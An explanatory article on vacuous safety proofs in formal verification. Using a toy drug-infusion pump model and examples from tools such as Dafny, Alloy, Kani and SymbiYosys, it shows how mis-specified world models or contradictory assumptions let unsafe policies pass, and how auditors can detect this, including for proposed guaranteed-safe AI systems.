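# Vacuous Safety Proofs and How to Check for Them

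## What a formal safety proof claims and how it can be empty

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a system behaves as its designers require. Hardware engineers use it to find faults in chip designs, and software engineers use it on code such as encryption libraries, where a rare bug can do great damage. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try, a proof covers every input that the mathematical description of the system allows. But if that description leaves no way for an accident to happen, the proof succeeds for any design, including a dangerous one. Engineers call such a result vacuous, and since the 1990s they have developed checks for catching it. The problem now also affects AI, because some researchers want to base the safety of AI systems on proofs of the same kind.

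### A pump, two policies and a proof

In a toy example, a pump infuses a drug into a patient, and a single number, the drug level L, describes the patient's condition. L starts at 0. At each step the pump gives a dose d of 0, 1 or 2 units and the body clears 1 unit, so the next level is L + d − 1. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 6 count as 6. An overdose is any level of 5 or more.

These rules are the world model, the mathematical description of the environment and of how the system's actions affect it. Each value of L is a state, each step from one level to the next is a transition, and a run is a sequence of states from the start. The dose is set not by these rules but by the policy, the rule the system under proof uses to pick its actions. The safe policy gives 2 while L is at most 3 and gives 1 otherwise, so the level climbs to 4 and stays there because the dose then equals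 the clearance. The bad policy always gives 2, so the level rises by 1 at every step and reaches 5, an overdose, at step 5.

The specification is the formal statement of what must always or never happen. Engineers often write it in a temporal logic, which is ordinary logic plus a few symbols for describing runs. AG means "in every reachable state", AX means "in every next state" and EF means "in some reachable state". The pump's specification is AG (L ≤ 4), meaning that the level is at most 4 in every state the pump can reach. Its negation, EF (L ≥ 5), means that the pump can reach an overdose.

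A → B means "if A, then B", and logicians count it as false only where A holds and B does not. So AG (L = 4 → AX (L ≤ 4)) means that whenever the level is 4, it does not rise in the next step. The safe policy meets this requirement and the bad policy violates it. Where A never occurs, A → B is true whatever B is. For example, "every patient on the ward received the right dose" and "every patient on the ward received the wrong dose" are both true of an empty ward. Logicians call this vacuous truth. Mathematicians find it harmless and even useful, for instance as the starting case of a proof by induction. It causes trouble in engineering because the person who reads the sentence assumes the ward has patients.

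The verifier is the program that proves, or checks a proof, that the policy meets the specification in the world model. For a system as small as the pump, it can collect all the reachable states. Under the safe policy, it starts with level 0, adds levels 1 to 4 to the set, finds that 4 leads only back to 4, and stops. The set {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} contains the start, no transition leads out of it, and no level in it is an overdose. These three facts prove that the policy meets the specification for runs of any length. Under the bad policy, the search reaches 5, which is an overdose, and the verifier returns the run 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as a counterexample.

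What the verifier has established is a relation between three mathematical objects: a policy, a specification and a model. No patient comes into it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed to build AI safety on this scheme. Their complaint about current practice is that testers and red teams (people who try to provoke bad behaviour) can find failures but cannot show that none remain. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one equipped with a quantitative safety guarantee, which a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together produce, and they attach three criteria:

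- The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof certificate, a bound on a probability, or an assurance that holds in the limit of more computation.
- The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification and, if feasible, over-approximates them conservatively.

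An over-approximation is a model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. If nobody knows whether a given patient clears 1 unit in a step or none, a cautious modeller lets the body do either at every step. The safe policy fails in this model, because a dose of 1 at level 4 with no clearance makes 5. A more timid policy, which gives 2 up to level 2, 1 at level 3 and nothing at level 4, passes, and its proof holds for fast patients, slow patients and patients who switch between the two. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the same way, because a model that predicted human behaviour accurately would itself be a powerful AI system. Their world model would allow a set of possible behaviours for each person, and they would require the verifier to validate the specification against every one of them.

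Their formal version is more general than the pump. A policy takes the whole history of observations and actions and returns probabilities for the next action. A world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns each pair of a policy π and a world model m a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if that number is in a permissible set. For the pump, ψ(π, m) can be 1 when no reachable state is an overdose and 0 otherwise, with 1 the only permissible value.

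### One wrong number

Now suppose that whoever wrote the pump's model typed 4 where 6 belonged, so that the level can never exceed 4. The levels over the first six steps come out like this:

| Policy and model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy, correct model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Bad policy, correct model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Safe policy, level capped at 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
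| Bad policy, level capped at 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The verifier now proves both policies safe without making an error, since AG (L ≤ 4) is true of the bad policy in the capped model. The proof looks the same as before because the reachable states are again {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} and no transition leads out of them. In the correct model, the safe policy stays within these states by cutting its dose at level 4, whereas the capped model has no levels above 4. An auditor who saw only the list of reachable states could not tell the two cases apart.

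This is vacuous satisfaction, where the specification holds for a reason unrelated to the policy's safety. In the notation above, ψ(π, m) equals 1 for every policy π when m is the capped model. Nobody notices because the verifier computes ψ for only one policy. To check any safety proof for this problem, we can ask whether it would also have succeeded for an unsafe policy.

A "yes" doesn't necessarily mean that somebody made a mistake. If the pump's reservoir held only 4 units and nobody could refill it, the cap would be correct and every policy would be safe. The safety would come from the reservoir, so an inspector should examine that instead of the software. With an ordinary reservoir, the capped model is over-constrained, meaning it rules out behaviour the real system can show. That breaks the third criterion of Dalrymple and colleagues, but a verifier that receives only the model can't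 test this criterion, because it concerns how the model relates to a real patient.

### Why success comes without an explanation

A verifier that rejects the bad policy returns six numbers that anyone can check by addition, but it has nothing comparable to return when it accepts a policy. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, trace this difference to the logical form of the claims. That a program is unsafe is a Σ₁ claim, meaning that some violation exists, so a single bad run proves it. That a program is safe is a Π₁ claim, meaning that no possible run contains a violation. One bad run refutes it, but no finite list of good runs proves it in general, so being sure requires a derivation that covers every case at once.

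Kang and Kim also put two conditions on the formal system in which such a derivation counts. The system has to be consistent, because every statement can be derived in an inconsistent one. It also has to be chosen before the statement to prove, because otherwise one could pick a system that makes the statement derivable. The second condition is easy to violate gradually. A modeller whose proof fails will look at the counterexample, decide that it could not happen in practice, add an assumption to exclude it and run the verifier again. This is normal and often correct, but after twenty rounds the assumptions may reflect the modeller's wish for a proof as much as the facts about the pump.

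Checking the derivation does not help much either. A proof checker confirms that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises are true of the world, and an ordinary checker does not report which premises the proof relied on.

Toolmakers long saw no need to report anything beyond success. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi (2003) note that this seems reasonable, since a positive answer means the design is correct with respect to its specification. They then give reasons for suspicion. The engineers may have modelled the design or its intended behaviour wrongly, or the specification may be incomplete. *Sanity Checks in Formal Verification* reports that most model checkers, which explore a model's states automatically, give the user a counterexample with a negative answer but no further information with a positive one.

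In *Vacuity in Testing*, Ball and Kupferman quote an estimate by Beer and colleagues, who gave vacuity its first formal treatment. In their experience, typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously during the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and the vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. That is a high rate for a fault that looks exactly like a successful proof. But the estimate comes from one team's own projects, and models are roughest during first runs, so it is weak evidence about the rate in finished proofs.

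### Four sources of emptiness

Assumptions can contradict each other. The pump's rules start L at 0. If somebody adds a line from a data sheet about patients already on the drug, requiring that L is always at least 1, no run satisfies both. AG (L ≤ 4) then holds because there are no runs left to violate it, and AG (L ≥ 5) holds for the same reason.

Real contradictions are harder to spot than that. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) gives an example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The example assumes that a search function, not yet written, returns a position strictly between two given positions in a list. Other code then calls the function with positions 0 and 1, which have no whole number between them. Dafny proves that the list 42, 43 contains 45 at the returned position, and by default it gives no warning. The assumption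 looks fine until some code calls the function with two neighbouring positions.

Harm can also be unreachable even when the assumptions are consistent. The capped pump model, for example, has many runs, but none ends in an overdose under any policy. One can check for this by removing the policy, letting the pump give any dose at any step, and searching for a run that ends at level 5. Such a run exists in the correct model but not in the capped one.

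Even when the model is correct, part of a specification can hold only because its condition never occurs. Suppose the pump's specification includes a recovery rule, AG (L ≥ 5 → AX (L ≤ 4)), which means that after any overdose the level is back in the safe range one step later. The safe policy satisfies this rule in the correct model because the level never reaches 5. But that policy gives 1 unit at every level above 3, so if a nurse's injection brought the patient to 5, the pump would hold the patient there indefinitely, even though the recovery rule had been proved.

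Engineers call this antecedent failure, in which an "if A then B" requirement holds only because A never occurs. Ball and Kupferman's standard example is the rule that every request is eventually granted, which any system satisfies if nobody ever sends a request. They note that the early work on "suspecting a positive answer" began with this pattern, and that the formal definition of vacuity grew out of it as researchers asked which parts of a specification they could change without affecting the result. The proof that the safe policy avoids overdose still holds, because only the recovery rule is empty. An auditor therefore has to examine a specification clause by clause.

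The last way a proof can be empty is by relying on an assumption that the policy itself can break. The pump's model assumes that the body clears 1 unit per step. Suppose that in a real patient a few steps at level 4 strain the kidneys, and clearance drops to 0. The safe policy holds the level at 4, so it causes this drop, its proof no longer applies, and the next dose of 1 raises the level to 5. The problem is worse when the assumption is part of the specification, as in "if the body keeps clearing 1 unit per step, the level never exceeds 4", because a policy that ruins the kidneys then meets the requirement by making the "if" part false.

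Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that a safety estimate for autonomous vehicles based on a million test miles may no longer hold if human drivers get used to the vehicles and start driving more aggressively around them. They add that using powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations, and they advise assuming that conditions will shift. A proof based on a world model has the same problem unless the model includes the system's effect on the conditions the proof assumes.

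### Trivial bounds and the pump that does nothing

A guarantee can be worthless even when the model is correct. "The probability of an overdose is at most 1" is a trivial bound, meaning that it excludes nothing. In the capped pump example, correcting the cap from 4 to 6 makes the proof for the bad policy fail. No correction to a model could make the trivial bound false, so the only remedy is to prove a smaller bound.

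A safety bound can also become too weak to be useful. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule that allows for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, then a policy that a verifier has proved safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound is about 0.90 after 100 steps, 0.37 after 1,000, and less than 0.0001 after 10,000, so a proof that still holds within the model can guarantee almost nothing about the real world.

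A pump that always gives 0 also satisfies AG (L ≤ 4), because its level never leaves 0. This proof is not vacuous, since the same verifier with the same model and specification rejects the bad policy, but the patient gets no drug. The specification also needs to require treatment. Adding EF (L ≥ 3), which requires the level to reach 3 at some point, rejects the idle pump and keeps the safe policy. Dalrymple and colleagues do the same in their autonomous car example, where the specification covers functionality as well as safety. The added requirement does not prevent vacuous proofs, however, because in the capped model the bad policy also reaches level 3 and passes both requirements.

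Doing nothing is not always safe, either. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody should simply disable a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving, and they ask for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. Similarly, if too low a level of the drug can kill a patient, a pump that gives nothing is dangerous, and a specification that allows it has left out a harm. The model doesn't include the effect of too little drug, so it can't be used to determine whether the idle pump is useless or deadly.

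## Checking that the assumptions do not contradict each other

A verifier assumes a starting state, the rules that lead from one state to the next, and any facts that somebody added later to get a proof through. If these assumptions contradict each other, the proof is worthless whatever the policy does, so an auditor should check for contradictions first.

Contradictory assumptions imply every statement. Suppose a pump model contains both "L starts at 0" and "L does not start at 0". Since L starts at 0, the sentence "L starts at 0 or the patient is safe" is true, because an "or" needs only one true side. But L does not start at 0, so the left side is false. The right side must then be true, so the patient is safe. The same argument proves that the patient is dead if the right side is "the patient is dead".

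If a model has no runs, a model checker finds none that break the specification, so the check passes. This happens in the pump model that starts L at 0 and also requires it to be at least 1. Adding the treatment requirement EF (L ≥ 3) doesn't help, because a checker normally counts it as true if the level can reach 3 from every permitted starting state, and this model has no starting states.

### Three queries

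An auditor can look for contradictions with three queries, none of which needs the policy or the specification:

1. Ask the prover to derive "false" from the assumptions alone. If it succeeds, they contradict each other.
2. Ask for one concrete initial state, with a value for every variable, that satisfies all the assumptions.
3. For every reachable state and every available action, ask for a next state.

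Trying to derive "false" from the assumptions is usually the easiest check, but the auditor learns little if the prover fails, because the assumptions may be consistent or the prover may have run out of time. A concrete initial state that satisfies the assumptions is better evidence because anyone can check the numbers by hand. Alloy, a modelling language for describing systems by constraints, has a "run" command that searches for an example. Alloy's *Overconstraint*, a page on modelling mistakes, recommends it because a model with no examples has no counterexamples either.

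The next-state query catches contradictions that the other two miss. Suppose somebody reads in a data sheet that a dose of 2 raises the level by at least 2, and adds this to the pump's assumptions. The figure may be right for a drug the body has not yet begun to clear. But the model already subtracts 1 unit per step, so in the model a dose of 2 raises the level by exactly 1. From level 0, the doses work out like this:

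| Dose | Next level by the pump's rules | Next level by the added assumption | Possible next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no requirement | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | no requirement | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | at least 2 | none |

The prover can't derive "false" from these assumptions, because a pump that always gives 0 satisfies all of them. The model also has an initial state, L = 0. An ordinary deadlock check, which tests whether each state has at least one next state, passes too. But the bad policy gives 2 at level 0, so it has no run that gets past the initial state. The verifier finds that 0 is the only reachable state and proves the policy safe. The safe policy also gives 2 at level 0, so its proof is now vacuous too.

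The effect of the added assumption depends on how the modeller writes the rule. If the rule defines the next level as a function that has a value for every level and dose, the assumption contradicts it and the prover can derive "false". If the rules are constraints that each run has to satisfy, the contradiction only removes runs.

A more cautious modeller might have written "at least 1", which agrees with the pump's rules up to level 5 and fails only at level 6, where the cap stops a dose of 2 from raising the level. This dead end is harmless because the patient has already overdosed at level 5. The same dead end at level 4 would prevent the model from reaching any overdose, since a dose of 2 at level 4 is the only way to reach level 5. After repairing a dead end, an auditor has to run the query again, because the repaired model can reach new states.

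Some dead ends are deliberate. A modeller who knows that the pump's motor can't deliver 2 units against high pressure may forbid that transition. But the software can still send the command, and the motor might then deliver 1 unit or stall. The model has to include the actual outcome, or a policy that issues impossible commands will pass the safety check.

### Physical models that stop

The pump moves in steps, but cars and trains move continuously while software intervenes from time to time. Engineers call such combinations hybrid systems. Platzer's *Hybrid Dynamical Systems Logic and Its Refinements* presents a logic for them, called differential dynamic logic, with two basic kinds of formula. [α]φ means that every run of the system α satisfies φ, and ⟨α⟩φ means that some run of α ends with φ true. A safety proof establishes a formula of the form [α]φ, which is true whenever α has no runs.

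Modellers write their assumptions as tests in this logic, which makes it easy to exclude runs. For example, a modeller might let another car take any speed and then test that the speed is plausible. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2024) explain in *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe* that if a test fails, the run aborts and drops out of the set of possible behaviours. Formally, if ?P is a test of P, then [?P]φ is equivalent to P → φ. A test that can never succeed therefore produces antecedent failure for everything after it.

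To find out whether α has any run, one can try to prove ⟨α⟩true. But a controller usually works in a loop, and the logic allows a loop to repeat zero times. The loop as a whole therefore always has a run, the one in which it does nothing, so the query has to be about a single pass. If a pass consists of a controller step, ctrl, and then a stretch of physics, plant, a modeller can prove

I → ⟨ctrl⟩true and I → [ctrl]⟨plant⟩true

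where I is the loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every pass preserves. The left formula means that the controller always has some output. The right one means that the physics can continue after any output the controller may choose. Together they do for a hybrid model what the next-state query does for the pump.

A model can also stop time from advancing. In *Lecture Notes on Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer gives each differential equation an evolution domain, a region that the system must stay in while it follows that equation. The model stops the system before it can leave. This is useful for giving the controller its turn, for instance by limiting how long the system can follow the equation before the controller runs again, but Platzer notes that real physics does not stop.

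Suppose the pump is modelled in continuous time, with L rising at the rate d − 1 and L ≤ 4 as the evolution domain. Under a constant dose of 2, the level reaches 4 after four time units, and then no more time can pass. The loop can still repeat forever, but every later pass takes zero time, so L ≤ 4 is provable even for the bad policy. Checking ⟨plant⟩true does not reveal the problem, because a run can have zero length. The modeller has to check ⟨plant⟩(τ > 0), where τ is a clock that starts at 0 in each pass.

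Whether a domain is acceptable depends on what enforces it. In a ping-pong example in *Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer calls it justifiable to assume that the ball stays above the ground, but questionable to confine it below height 5 to help the controller. His reason is that controllers, unlike physics, do not run all the time.

Selvaraj and colleagues show that such mistakes can occur in a realistic model of a safety controller for automated driving. For example, if the assumptions allow the car only to brake, a faulty controller can pass because the proof establishes nothing about the controller. They give conditions relating the assumptions to the loop invariant and prove that, when these hold, this kind of error has not let a faulty controller through. In their example, the conditions worked as intended for both a faulty and a correct controller. The conditions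 cover only the modelling errors they studied, so the rest of the model could still be wrong.

### Smoke tests

Verifiers for ordinary software usually prove one procedure at a time, so they can test for contradictions at many points in the code. The usual method is a smoke test, in which the tool inserts the statement "assert false" and tries to prove it. If the proof succeeds, either the assumptions are contradictory or no run reaches that point. Tomb and Joshi list three tools that offer smoke tests: Why3, Frama-C (which analyses C programs), and Boogie (the intermediate language into which Dafny translates its programs).

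Some tools run such checks only if the user asks for them. Certora's *Vacuity*, a chapter of the manual for its smart contract prover (smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain), explains that by default the prover marks a rule as verified when no computation path satisfies the rule's requirements. With the option "rule_sanity", the prover also checks for such rules.

One of Certora's examples resembles the pump's dose of 2. A rule assumes that a user withdraws more than their balance, then calls the function that subtracts the amount. The result would be negative, so the contract cancels the call. The prover ignores cancelled calls by default, which leaves no execution to check, so even "assert false" passes. The assumption and the contract are each fine on their own, but the assumption rules out every call that the contract would complete. The fix is to include cancelled calls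 in the analysis and prove that this call is always cancelled.

Smoke tests can produce too many warnings to read. Tomb and Joshi ran Boogie's smoke test on a private project with about 11,000 proof goals and got 2,897 warnings. Dafny's newer analysis gave 78 on the same project, including warnings about assumptions that were merely unnecessary, and took about three quarters as long. The comparison covers only one of their four projects because the smoke test failed on many of the others, and a better implementation of the smoke test might produce better results.

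### Locating the conflict

A warning that the assumptions contradict each other does not identify which ones conflict, and a large model may have hundreds. *Debugging Overconstrained Declarative Models Using Unsatisfiable Cores* (Shlyakhter, Seater et al., 2003) addresses this problem for Alloy. Alloy's checker gives the model's constraints and the negation of the specification to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a set of constraints true. If no values satisfy them all, there is no counterexample, and the specification holds up to the system size the user chose to search.

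Many solvers can also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints that cannot be satisfied together. Shlyakhter and colleagues label each constraint with the part of the model it came from, so their tool can show the user which parts contributed to the core. Changing the other parts in any way leaves the constraints unsatisfiable. If the specification is missing from the core, the model is over-constrained, because its assumptions contradict each other. If the core contains only the specification, the specification is a tautology, true in any model.

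For the pump with the bad policy and the added assumption, one core consists of the rule for the next level, the dose of 2 and the data-sheet line. It doesn't include the negated specification, so the contradiction is obvious. But if the solver considers only the first step, it may instead return a core consisting of the start at 0, the rule for the next level, the dose of 2 and a level of 5 one step later. This core includes the negated specification and leaves out the data-sheet line, so it looks like a genuine proof.

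Dafny warns of a contradiction when the core leaves out the statement to be proved. For the search function that has to return a whole number between 0 and 1, it now reports that it proved the false assertion "using contradictory assumptions". The user has to switch this check on, and Dafny (2023) estimates that it adds about 30% to verification time. Tomb and Joshi later measured increases of 20% to 73% in total time on four projects, but the median query took about as long as before, so a few hard queries account for most of the increase. Dafny can still miss contradictions, because a solver's core may contain constraints that the proof did not need.

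The most serious contradiction that Tomb and Joshi found was in the background axioms that Dafny itself adds to every proof, so an auditor who read only the assumptions that the modeller wrote would have missed it. It accounted for 69 of the 301 warnings on an Amazon cryptography library. Dafny's developers have since fixed it.

Some contradictions are intentional, because a proof by contradiction starts by assuming the opposite of its conclusion. Three of the four projects contained such proofs, and Dafny lets programmers mark them to silence the warning.

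Cores have also helped find mistakes in models that their authors trusted. Shlyakhter and colleagues' model of Firewire, a standard for connecting devices, declared seven types of operation, but the command that ran the analysis allowed at most six. No system could satisfy both, so every check passed. The core pointed to the declaration immediately. Torlak, Chang and Jackson, in *Finding Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of Declarative Specifications*, later gave an algorithm for finding cores from which nothing can be removed. Such a core can also show an auditor which assumptions a genuine proof needs.

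### Replacing the goal

A finished proof can also be tested without a solver's core. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) use AI agents to translate a reference work on mathematical functions into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They test a proof by replacing the theorem's conclusion with VacQ, an opaque statement about which Lean has no information, and compiling the original proof again. If it still compiles, the proof did not depend on that conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other.

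The case that led them to build this check concerns the Fresnel integral C(z), a function used in optics. It has infinitely many zeros among the complex numbers whose real and imaginary parts are both positive. The reference work lists these zeros by increasing absolute value, but the Lean version assumed a list of all of them in order of increasing real part. No such list exists, because it would have to start with the zero that has the smallest real part, and there isn't one. As the zeros get larger in absolute value, some of them come arbitrarily close to the real axis, so their imaginary parts become tiny. Swapping the real and imaginary parts of any zero gives another zero, so there are also zeros with arbitrarily small real parts.

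The language models that compared the Lean statement with the original rated it faithful, every competing method also accepted it, and the proof compiled. However, Mei and Douglas found the contradiction by reviewing the proof before they designed the check, so this case shows how the check works but is little evidence of how many other contradictions it would find.

Mei and Douglas's vacuity check gave weaker results on other people's work. It raised 12 flags on 617 statements from research-level Lean projects, and expert review found 4 real defects and 8 false alarms. The check also flags statements that trivial proof methods can settle, many of which are legitimate. Mei and Douglas accept false alarms in order to catch more errors. The check can also miss contradictions, because a proof that first rearranges its goal and then uses contradictory hypotheses will not compile with VacQ in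 place of the goal, and so will not be flagged.

### Consistent but wrong

A model can rule out real behaviour without contradicting itself, and then even cores may not reveal the problem. Shlyakhter and colleagues checked a model of Iolus, a scheme for sending encrypted messages to groups, in which each subgroup should have its own key. The model mistakenly gave a key to the entire group instead, which excluded many legitimate runs. The check of a security property passed, and its core contained most of the model, which normally suggests that a proof is sound. They found the error only when they limited the check to runs with at least three key servers and the rules for the system's steps vanished from the core. In another Firewire model, one misplaced keyword ruled out all but the shortest runs for most network layouts, and the cores did not show where the error was.

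The pump with its level capped at 4 passes all three queries. The prover can't derive "false", L = 0 is an initial state, and each of the five levels has a next level for each of the three doses. So the assumptions are consistent, but the verifier still proves the bad policy safe.

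## Checking that harm is possible in the world model

The model of the capped pump has many runs, but none in which the patient is harmed, so the auditor has to search specifically for a run that ends in harm. This search has to leave out the policy, because the proof has already established that an overdose is unreachable with the policy in place, as it should be if the policy is safe. The proof has not established whether the policy is the reason.

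To check that harm is possible, the auditor removes the policy. The resulting free-action model keeps the rules of the world but allows any available action at each step. The auditor then checks whether EF harm holds, meaning that some run reaches the harm the specification forbids. Such a run is a harm witness. If one exists, a bad enough policy could follow it, so a policy that passes the proof must avoid it. If none exists, every policy passes, because every run under a policy is also a run of the free-action model.

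### The test on the pump

For the pump, the search starts at level 0 and collects every level that some sequence of doses can produce:

| Steps | Correct model | Level capped at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| 4 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 |
| 5 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 4 |
| 6 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 4 |

In the correct model, the shortest harm witness is five doses of 2. Smaller doses don't raise the level, so the other 242 sequences of five doses stay at 4 or below. In the capped model, the reachable set stops growing after step 4, and there is no harm witness of any length.

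This one search replaces a great many separate proofs. A policy that looks only at the current level picks one of 3 doses for each of 7 levels, which makes 3⁷ = 2,187 policies, not counting policies with a memory. In the correct model, only 9 of the 2,187 cause an overdose, the ones that give 2 at every level from 0 to 4. In the capped model, none do. An auditor who tried a policy picked at random would therefore get the same result from both models more than 99% of the time. With a harm witness, the auditor doesn't have to guess, because giving the witness's dose at each level is a dangerous policy.

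### Guarantees that come from the environment alone

Chechik, Gheorghiu and Gurfinkel defined this problem in *Finding Environment Guarantees* (2007). They split a model into the component under analysis (for the pump, the policy) and its environment. The environment guarantees a property if the property holds no matter which component is placed in it. Their introductory example is a traffic-light controller that must eventually show green whenever a car trips a sensor. If a modeling mistake keeps the sensor off forever, any controller meets the requirement, including one that never shows green.

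Trying every possible component is infeasible for systems much larger than the pump. But for properties that constrain all runs, such as "never an overdose", Chechik and colleagues prove that it is enough to try the component that changes its outputs arbitrarily at every step, because it allows every run that any other component allows. The environment guarantees such a property exactly when the property holds with this component in place, which is what the free-action test checks. In NuSMV, the model checker they used, a variable without a rule may take any value at any step, so an auditor can run the test by deleting the component's rules and checking the property again.

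They tried this on a published model of TCAS II, the system that warns airline pilots of a possible collision and advises them to climb or descend. The component was one aircraft's TCAS, and the environment was a neighbouring aircraft. The full model satisfied all four properties they checked. Three still held after they deleted the component's rules, including the property that the advice never switches directly from climbing faster to descending faster. In this model the neighbouring aircraft effectively controlled the advice, apparently because a modeller had simplified away much of the logic that computes it. The finding applies to a research model, not the equipment in aircraft, and four properties of one model are weak evidence of how common the fault is. Still, other researchers had already published a verification study based on that model.

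Checking each property took 4 to 6 seconds on the environment alone, compared with 21 to 41 seconds on the full model. Chechik and colleagues suggest running the environment check before the main proof, since a property that holds for the environment alone will hold for any component.

The shortcut does not work for requirements that something be possible. The pump's treatment requirement, EF (L ≥ 3), holds in the free-action model, but the pump that always gives 0 violates it. Chechik and colleagues propose a more general method for such requirements that can also return "maybe". They had not implemented the method for all of these requirements, and the environment may still guarantee a property when the method returns "maybe".

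### Cover statements

Hardware engineers use cover statements to search for witnesses. YosysHQ's *Formal extensions to Verilog*, part of the manual for the verification tool SymbiYosys, describes three basic commands. An "assume" restricts the runs the tool considers, an "assert" gives a condition the tool tries to violate, and a "cover" gives a condition the tool tries to reach. To test the pump, an engineer would let the solver choose a new dose at every step, assume the dose is at most 2, and write a cover for L ≥ 5.

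The manual describes two behaviors that can make this test fail even when the model is correct. First, the tool searches only the first N states, where N is a setting. The overdose is the sixth state of its run, counting the start as the first, so the cover fails if N is 5. Second, a cover fails if reaching it would break an assertion. If the file still contains "assert L ≤ 4", the tool will never find a witness for L ≥ 5, whatever the model, so the engineer has to remove the assertion first.

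Software verifiers have adopted the idea. *Cover statement*, a design document for the Rust verifier Kani, gives an example in which the proof assumes that a list has fewer than 5 elements and a cover then checks whether it can have 5. Kani reports a cover as unsatisfiable if no run can satisfy it, and as unreachable if no run gets to that line. Neither result makes the verification fail by default, because several proofs may share code and a cover may be irrelevant to some of them. An auditor who receives a report of success should therefore ask for the cover results as well.

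Engineers sometimes write their covers last, and until then they can miss a vacuous proof. ZipCPU (2018), a blog about a small processor of the same name, reported that the processor had passed a formal check for 40 clock cycles. The blogger had not yet written any covers, and he added that he might have "carelessly assumed away a portion of the proof" without being able to tell.

### The procedure

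For a proof with several hazards, the test becomes a sequence of five steps:

1. List the hazards from sources outside the model, such as incident reports and conversations with nurses, and write each one as a condition on the model's state.
2. Search the free-action model for a witness to each hazard separately.
3. Show every witness to a domain expert and ask whether it could happen to a real patient.
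4. If the proof covers only a limited number of steps, extend it beyond the shortest witness.
5. Turn each witness into a known-bad policy, run the original verifier on it with the original specification and settings, and confirm that it fails.

Searching for each hazard separately matters because a combined search returns whichever is easiest to reach. Suppose the hospital also counts three steps in a row at level 0 as harm, since the patient then gets no treatment. A search for "overdose or no treatment" succeeds even in the capped model, because a pump that stays at level 0 for three steps is a witness. The result therefore gives no sign that an overdose is impossible in that model.

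The expert catches witnesses that exist only by mistake. For example, suppose a typing error makes the pump's refill command set the patient's level to 6 instead of the reservoir's. The free-action model then contains an overdose, even though the cap at 4 still applies to ordinary doses. A nurse would immediately reject this witness, and the auditor would then correct the error, search again, and find none.

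If a search finds no witness, ZipCPU (2022) recommends reviewing the assumptions first, then switching them off to see whether one appears. It also suggests covering the last step that should be reachable, together with the inputs that ought to lead further. For the capped pump, this means asking for a run that reaches level 4 and then receives a dose of 2. The tool returns a run in which 2 units go in, 1 goes out and the level stays at 4, which shows that a unit has gone missing.

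Running a known-bad policy tests the specification and the verifier's settings along with the model. Suppose the model is correct but the specification has a typo and reads AG (L ≤ 6). The level never exceeds 6, so every policy passes. The witness search misses the error because it uses the condition L ≥ 5, which the auditor wrote independently of the specification. The error becomes obvious when the verifier accepts the pump that always gives 2.

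Kim, Park and colleagues, in *Sign-off with Bounded Formal Verification Proofs*, describe a similar habit at Samsung and the verification company Oski. When simulation finds a bug in a chip design, they try to reproduce it in the formal set-up. In one project, simulation revealed a condition they had overlooked, so they had to re-estimate how many steps the proof needed to cover.

### How a model hides harm

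A model can limit a variable in a way that reality does not. The pump's cap came from a typing error, but modellers also accidentally build the conclusion into the model. Shlyakhter and colleagues describe a model of a web cache, which stores copies of pages and must never deliver a stale one. The model included a rule that every server holds only fresh pages, and it counted the cache as a server. This meant the cache could never hold a stale page, so the check passed however it updated its copies. One of the researchers had made this mistake while simplifying an earlier model that treated caches and servers as different things. They report a similar mistake among beginners, who declare that a network has at most one leader when they are supposed to prove that its election procedure never produces two.

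Comparing the model with data may not expose such a limit. The correct and capped pump models agree on every run in which the level stays at 4 or below, so they fit equally well the records of a hospital that has never had an overdose. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, states more generally that predictive accuracy alone does not establish a world model's safety. Formula-based vacuity detection also misses the cap, because it varies the specification but not the model.

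The model may also be missing an action. Suppose a hospital protocol forbids a dose of 2 for a patient at level 4, so the modeller lists only doses 0 and 1 at that level. The free-action search then can't get past level 4. The software can still command a dose of 2, just as it can when the motor can't deliver 2 units against high pressure, so the dose belongs in the list of actions.

The environment model can also leave out behaviour that leads to harm. Suppose the modeller has data only from healthy volunteers, whose bodies clear 2 units per step once the level reaches 4. A dose of 2 then holds the level at 4, so no overdose is possible in the model, though a patient with weak kidneys could still have one. Over-approximating the environment fixes this. For example, if the model lets the body clear 0, 1 or 2 units at any step, the search finds an overdose again.

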